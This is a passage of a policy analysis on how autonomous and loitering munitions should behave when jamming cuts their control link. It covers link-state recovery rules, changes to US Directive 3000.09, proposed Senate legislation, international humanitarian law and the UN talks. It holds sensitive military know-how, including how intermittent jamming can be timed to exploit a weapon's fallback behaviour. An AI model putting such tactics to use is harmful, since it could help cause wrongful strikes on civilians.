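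Oktenli calls this switching "permission flapping". It is dangerous because whoever controls the interference also influences when the weapon may fire. An enemy could pause the jamming while the camera is pointing at a decoy. Intermittent jamming can also take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

### Hysteresis and four link states

Engineers prevent flapping with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat may turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it does not keep switching on and off around 20. In *HUNT* (2025), a navigation and tracking system for fast drones, the drone starts tracking a target only when its uncertainty about the target falls below a low threshold, and stops only when the uncertainty rises above a higher one.

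A waiting period has a similar effect. Suppose the weapon checks its link every second, and each reading is equally likely to be good or bad. If permission depends only on the latest reading, it changes about once every two seconds. If the weapon needs ten good readings in a row before permission returns, it will wait 34 minutes on average. On a healthy link, where 99 per cent of readings are good, the average wait under the same rule is about 11 seconds.

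The following table applies both ideas to a munition that needs an operator's approval. The times are examples.

| Link state | What the munition may do | What moves it to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Search, track, request approval and start an approved attack | Two seconds without a valid message, or too little capacity for a usable picture: degraded |
| Degraded | Search, track and send small pictures, but start no attack | Ten seconds without a valid message: lost. Messages and capacity return: recovering |
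| Lost | Navigate, search and track, but start no attack. All earlier approvals expire | One valid message: recovering |
| Recovering | Report its position and send a new picture for review, but start no attack | Ten seconds of unbroken messages and a position that matches the map: good. Any failure: degraded or lost |

In every state, a genuine abort takes effect at once, and a dive already under way may continue only while the last renewal is less than ten seconds old. After breaking off, the munition follows its fallback behaviour.

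When the link's status returns to "good", the munition can act on an approval, but an old approval does not become valid again. A human has to give a new one based on a new picture. This requirement protects the target area better than the ten-second wait does, because an enemy who knows about the wait can stop jamming for ten seconds but cannot supply the human decision.

### What slow recovery costs

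For a weapon that needs approval, a short wait may add no delay. Sending a new picture and getting an answer over the jammed link already takes 14 seconds, and the ten-second wait can run at the same time.

Longer waits can make the weapon useless. Suppose the link drops for 15 seconds in every minute, much like the interruptions one Ukrainian corps reported in October 2026. With a ten-second wait, the munition can get a new approval and finish its 20-second dive 34 seconds after the link returns, before the link drops again. With a 40-second wait, the link would drop before the dive ended, so the munition would break off every time.

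When a weapon attacks without individual approvals, the wait can't overlap with a human review, so all of it is added delay. For a gun defending a ship against missiles, even ten seconds may be too long. Oktenli gives no waiting time for such a gun or for any other weapon.

### Evidence from robots and computers

Oktenli's article makes its argument without an experiment, but he has also built software that works along these lines. *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) describes a program that uses evidence such as the operator's confirmation, the trend in sensor reliability and the time since lockout to score a system's readiness to regain authority. The program then restores authority in four phases. Oktenli ran more than 27,000 simulated trials, and lists the lack of tests with real hardware among the remaining gaps.

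*Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA, reports 350 simulation runs of a related system with graded levels of authority. The system took unsafe actions at a rate of 3.4 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for a simple on-off threshold and 18.7 per cent for Simplex, an established switching method. It differs from the other two in several ways, including how it assesses its sensors, so the result does not isolate the benefit of slow recovery. For the proposed tests on a small rover, the proposal defines an unsafe action as exceeding the speed or turning limit for the current level of authority, which has little to do with whether a weapon strikes the wrong target.

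A robot with the Simplex design has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify and a simpler one that engineers trust to keep it safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, and notes that a safe switching rule is easy to write because the instructor can do all the driving. The equivalent rule for a weapon is never to restore permission, so a recovery rule has to be judged by the useful strikes it allows as well as the bad ones it prevents.

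*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, sets a stricter condition for the high-performance controller to regain control than to keep it. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves that the robot stays safe and that this controller eventually regains control and does not immediately lose it again. The programmer chooses the actual limits. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), too short a wait causes frequent switching and possibly instability, while too long a wait makes the system slow to respond.

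Tests do not always show a benefit from hysteresis. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) used a minimum waiting time before a delivery robot's main controller could take over again. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) dropped the fixed wait and returned control once the robot's measured position and heading were well within safe limits. In simulation, making that margin stricter or removing it had no systematic effect on how closely the robot followed its path. Looking further ahead before each switch had a much larger effect. These results may not carry over to weapons, because a weapon cannot measure whether a jammer is about to start again in the way a robot can measure its distance from the path.

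Waiting before reacting to an apparent slowdown helped a great deal on a computer board. *QFabric* (Bhattacharya and Chakraborty, 2026) studied software that can move a task to a second processor when the first seems slow. The controller waits for three bad measurement periods in a row before moving a task, and keeps the move only if the task performs well during a probation period. When recorded timings were replayed in 30 test cases, the controller never moved a task, which was the right decision each time. Without the three-period rule, it made seven harmful moves, five of which were reversed after probation. One of the seven raised the 95th-percentile response delay to 177 times its previous value.

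QFabric waits before reacting to a fault, while Oktenli wants a weapon to react at once. The two are compatible because each puts the delay before the riskier change, which is moving the task for the computer and regaining permission to attack for the weapon. A solar telescope can use the opposite of Oktenli's rule, because separate software checks every command and a mistake with the exposure spoils only an observation. The control system in *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) stops using its remote AI model only after three failed connections, but restores full operation after one success.

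*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how a safety monitor can become too cautious. As the monitor looked further ahead, the share of acceptable driving that it wrongly rejected rose from 1 to 11 per cent. An intermediate setting gave the best overall compromise. A similar test for a weapon would vary the waiting time under intermittent jamming, with decoys and civilians in the scene, and count both wrong strikes and missed opportunities.

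Such a test also has to cover the software around the recovery rule. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) explains that a small drone's autopilot and mission software track their states separately, and that faulty transitions can abort missions. A munition's mission software might enter "recovering" while its autopilot continues the dive it began before the link failed.

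## What the rules require when communications fail

From 2012 to 2023, US policy included a rule specifically for armed drones that lose their communications link. The first version of Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, with "degraded or lost communications", they could engage only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected.

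The January 2023 version of the directive does not contain this sentence, or any other instruction about what a weapon must do when its link fails. It gives no reason for the deletion. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, went through the new version paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He comments on changes as small as an "and" that became an "or", but does not mention the deleted sentence.

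### The two versions compared

The 2012 sentence appeared in a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary procurement process. A weapon outside the list needed approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops could use it. The Pentagon could therefore still build a drone that chose its own targets after losing its link, with those officials' approval.

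The 2023 version has a similar list, which includes semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode meant to make them work as autonomous weapons. A drone programmed to start choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it still needs senior approval. Scharre describes this wording as a clarification. The drafters may have thought it made the older sentence unnecessary, though that is only an inference from the text.

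| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version | What changes for a weapon that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not engage newly selected targets | No specific rule | Designers no longer have an explicit requirement to meet |
| Autonomous modes | No separate rule | A weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior approval, with some exceptions | The rule also covers weapons that are not on unmanned platforms |
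| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints | The weapon has more limits at which it must stop or ask |
| Result of testing | Must "ensure" that the weapon meets the requirements | Must provide "sufficient confidence" | Officials can accept more uncertainty |
| Expected enemy | Adaptive | Adaptive, and using realistic and practicable countermeasures | Testers have a clearer duty to try jamming |
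| Supervised defences that need no senior approval | Those protecting crewed sites and vehicles from close by | Also remote defences, and those protecting uncrewed vehicles | Supervision may depend entirely on the link |
| Urgent waiver of senior approval | Three officials request it together | Any one of four officials can request it | A weapon can skip the review more easily |

### How much protection remains

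The two versions give much the same protection for deliberately programmed fallback behaviour. Under both, a munition that finishes its dive on a launcher the operator has approved is semi-autonomous, but one that searches for a different launcher needs senior approval.

The two rules differ when a weapon does something nobody intended. Suppose the link fails and the software switches targets from the launcher to a similar truck. The 2023 rule about modes does not apply because the munition has no autonomous mode, but the 2012 rule required engineers to design the munition to prevent this switch.

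The remaining requirement is a general duty to minimise failures and their consequences. In its 2023 glossary, the Department of Defense defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Under this definition, minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". That principle is sensible for weapons in general, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but it allows officials to weigh wrong strikes against military results in a case where the older directive required engineers to prevent them.

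Both versions also require a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended to end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Without a link it cannot get that input, so it has to stop. But this duty begins when the weapon cannot keep within its limits, which may be long after the link fails. If officials have approved an autonomous munition to search a certain area for an hour, and jamming cuts its link after ten minutes, it can go on selecting targets for another 50 minutes.

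For a semi-autonomous weapon, the stop-or-ask rule is stricter, because the operator intended the weapon to strike only the targets they selected. But it is hard to decide what the operator selected. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks from the formation.

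Without a working link, the drones cannot check with an operator and have to identify which tanks belonged to the formation themselves. A tank moving at 10 metres per second can travel 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 450 square kilometres. The drones may recognise the model, but under the 2023 glossary a particular model of tank is not a "specific target group". Unless they have tracked the tanks continuously, the drones should hold fire. The directive supports that conclusion but does not state it, and it does not specify how long an approval lasts.

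The 2023 version protects people better in one respect, because its rule about autonomous modes covers both munitions and platforms. The 2012 sentence covered only weapons on or integrated with unmanned platforms, so a lawyer could argue that it did not apply to a loitering munition launched by a soldier. Overall, though, deleting the 2012 sentence weakened the protection against mistakes after a link fails and removed a simple requirement that a tester could check by switching off the radio.

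### Supervising a weapon from far away

A change to the rules for defensive weapons may matter more than the deleted sentence. Under the 2012 version, a supervised autonomous weapon did not need senior review if it defended a crewed base or vehicle and did not select people as targets. Scharre points out that the weapon therefore had to be near people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

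The 2023 version still limits these weapons to attacking equipment, but it no longer requires anyone to be nearby. A gun can now defend a base from another location, or protect an uncrewed ship, without senior review. The operator may be able to stop the gun only over the communication link.

The glossary offers some protection when communications fail. An operator-supervised weapon must let operators intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the causes of failure include jamming and degraded communications. This implies that a remote gun needs a second way for the operator to stop it, or has to stop by itself when the link fails. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on combining two definitions, and a commander whose ship is under missile attack would have good reason to prefer a different one.

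### US policy does not require a human in the loop

The United States does not require a person to approve every target an autonomous weapon attacks, because a commander can exercise the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" before launch. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". A link failure after launch therefore does not necessarily violate the policy.

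The phrase is deliberately flexible. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of human judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon, according to Just Security. On the article's reading, the directive does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and the article mentions no reports that the United States has deployed one. But the directive does not prohibit such weapons. It lets senior officials approve them, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

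The belief probably persists because the directive gives developers a reason to keep a person in the decision. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected avoids the senior review. That incentive disappears if jamming makes the weapon ineffective, because the delay of a review may then seem worth accepting to get a weapon that works.

Congress has tried to keep track of how the Pentagon uses this freedom. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 added a requirement for annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon concerned and the expected duration.

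### Testing with the link broken

The directive's testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Testers have to check that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. It would be hard to argue that jamming is unrealistic after its use in Ukraine. The Pentagon's testing office also issued a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, in December 2024.

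The Department of Defense requires additional testing, as its testing office directs, for each new or revised operating state of a weapon. In the example of a munition that restores its permissions slowly, these states include "good", "degraded", "lost" and "recovering". Changes to the rules for moving between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

Four states allow 12 moves between them, and the example munition uses seven. Testers would have to check that those seven happen when they should and that the other five never happen. The most dangerous of the five is a move from "lost" straight to "good", which would restore permission to attack without a fresh picture or a waiting period. The directive gives a reason for this test but does not specify which moves a weapon may make.

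### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered on 5 June that the directive be updated within 90 days, and it also requires a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared in public by early December. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so the public may not see all the new rules.

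The memorandum aims to speed up the use of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not mention weapons that lose communications, though monitoring and correcting a weapon in flight both normally depend on the link. An updated directive could use the definition to require a safe fallback, or treat limits set before launch as enough control.

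The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. This could cover trouble like Ukraine's with Starshield, if the Pentagon counts the satellite link as part of the AI system. A contract might then stop a satellite company from slowing its service, but it would not stop an enemy from jamming the link.

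A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking him to answer six questions by 26 June. He warned that hurried changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the Pentagon is balancing speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates weapons to cause such incidents (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). None of the six questions deals directly with lost links, but an enemy who knew a weapon's fallback behaviour could cause an incident by jamming its link at the right moment.

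The Pentagon has meanwhile kept moving towards wider use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set out the next steps for a new command, which will unite the military's scattered drone programmes and should begin operating by October 2027.

### What senators have proposed

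Congress could put its own rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and end an attack. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets.

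Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), also calls for manual control as a fail-safe when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". This works if the enemy is spoofing GPS or fooling the recognition software, because a person can take over. It also works for a gun with a crew beside it. But if the enemy is jamming the link to a remote operator, manual control is the first thing lost. In the earlier jamming example, live video needed 160 times the data rate that remained. A fail-safe for a jammed link has to be something the weapon can do by itself, such as holding fire.

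Kelly's bill qualifies the requirement twice, with "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that manual control is not appropriate for a small munition designed to fly without a link.

The bill's testing rules address the problem better. Before the military fields a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision, an independent team would have to attack it under realistic conditions, including jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of weapons that selected targets against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. Those reports could include mistakes that operators caught while the link worked, which would help show what the same software might do without an operator.

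Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the committee adopted a provision from Kelly on "ultimate human responsibility". But the committee's framework largely follows another bill, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). That bill would turn the existing stop-or-ask rule into law. It would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons and to have a way to deactivate any that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

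Their bill would let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that nobody monitors continuously if, after a review, the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than continuously supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This process could produce a useful public argument about evidence, but much would depend on how the weapons are compared, since a supervised weapon may look unreliable in heavy jamming simply because it holds fire.

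The rules would also need people to enforce them. The committee made the Pentagon's operational testing office mainly responsible for checking weapons against adaptive enemies. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

The committee's June text is still a proposal. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated version of the defence bill on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had not settled all their differences.

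### The duty to cancel an attack

The main international rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

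If the image link fails before approval, the operator cannot verify the target from the weapon's picture and must either find other evidence or refuse approval. The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply, because it depends on somebody learning that something is wrong. If an ambulance stops beside the launcher after the link has failed, the operator will not know, and if the weapon's software cannot recognise an ambulance, the danger does not become apparent to anyone.

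On a narrow reading, nobody has broken the rule in that case. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell, and that alone does not make firing it unlawful. The comparison is fair for a munition in the last 20 seconds of its dive, but much less convincing for one that searches over a town for an hour, because people may arrive there long after the commander last had any information.

A better reading is that the commander must consider the link before launch. Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. A commander who expects jamming can foresee that nobody will be able to cancel the attack, and can choose a shorter search, an area without civilians, a fibre-optic drone or a munition that holds fire when it loses contact. What is feasible depends partly on military circumstances, so the law does not require a link that never fails. But holding fire needs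 no new equipment. Its main drawback is that the force gives up some strikes, which will often be hard to use as an excuse where civilians are likely to be present.

The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The disagreement over lost links is therefore mostly about what those precautions include.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new rules banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and the situations in which forces may use them, along with requirements for effective supervision and timely deactivation. It did not specify what a weapon should do when its link fails. But if supervision has to continue throughout an attack, a weapon that loses contact must stop, because otherwise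 an enemy could jam the link and the attack would continue unsupervised.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Just Security, they later set up a group of governmental experts, which was still discussing draft text in 2025. The UN's 2023 *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding agreement by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

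The expert group had to settle the elements of a possible agreement by consensus, in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its draft would prohibit weapons that a force cannot use lawfully and regulate others through "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In 2023 the group had already agreed that states must, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation. A commander can set all these limits before launch, so they would still apply after a link fails. But they would not require that a person approve each target or be able to stop the weapon. The, term "context-appropriate" also lets each state decide whether jamming calls for more human control or less.

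More than 120 states, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, support a binding treaty. They argue that existing law was written for human decisions and that states will not keep voluntary promises under military pressure. The war in Ukraine is some evidence for the second claim, because jamming has pushed both sides to give software more of the work.

The United States, Russia, India and Israel have opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. They argue that existing law already covers these weapons and that better software may make attacks more accurate. A state that accepted strict rules on lost links would also give its enemies a stronger reason to jam its communications, unless those enemies faced the same restriction.

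China has supported a ban on a narrow group of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Under its proposal, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has several features at once, including that nobody can terminate it after it starts. The ban would probably not cover a drone that obeys abort commands until somebody jams it.

A treaty rule about fallback behaviour would be hard to verify, because a software setting can determine whether the same drone holds fire or attacks. Inspectors could approve a drone in peacetime and its owner could change the setting the next day. A requirement to carry a working command receiver would be easier to check. The missing antenna on Russia's Molniya drones, for example, meant that no one could approve an attack during the flight. But finding a receiver in the wreckage would not show whether anyone had used it, or what the weapon did after the signal stopped.
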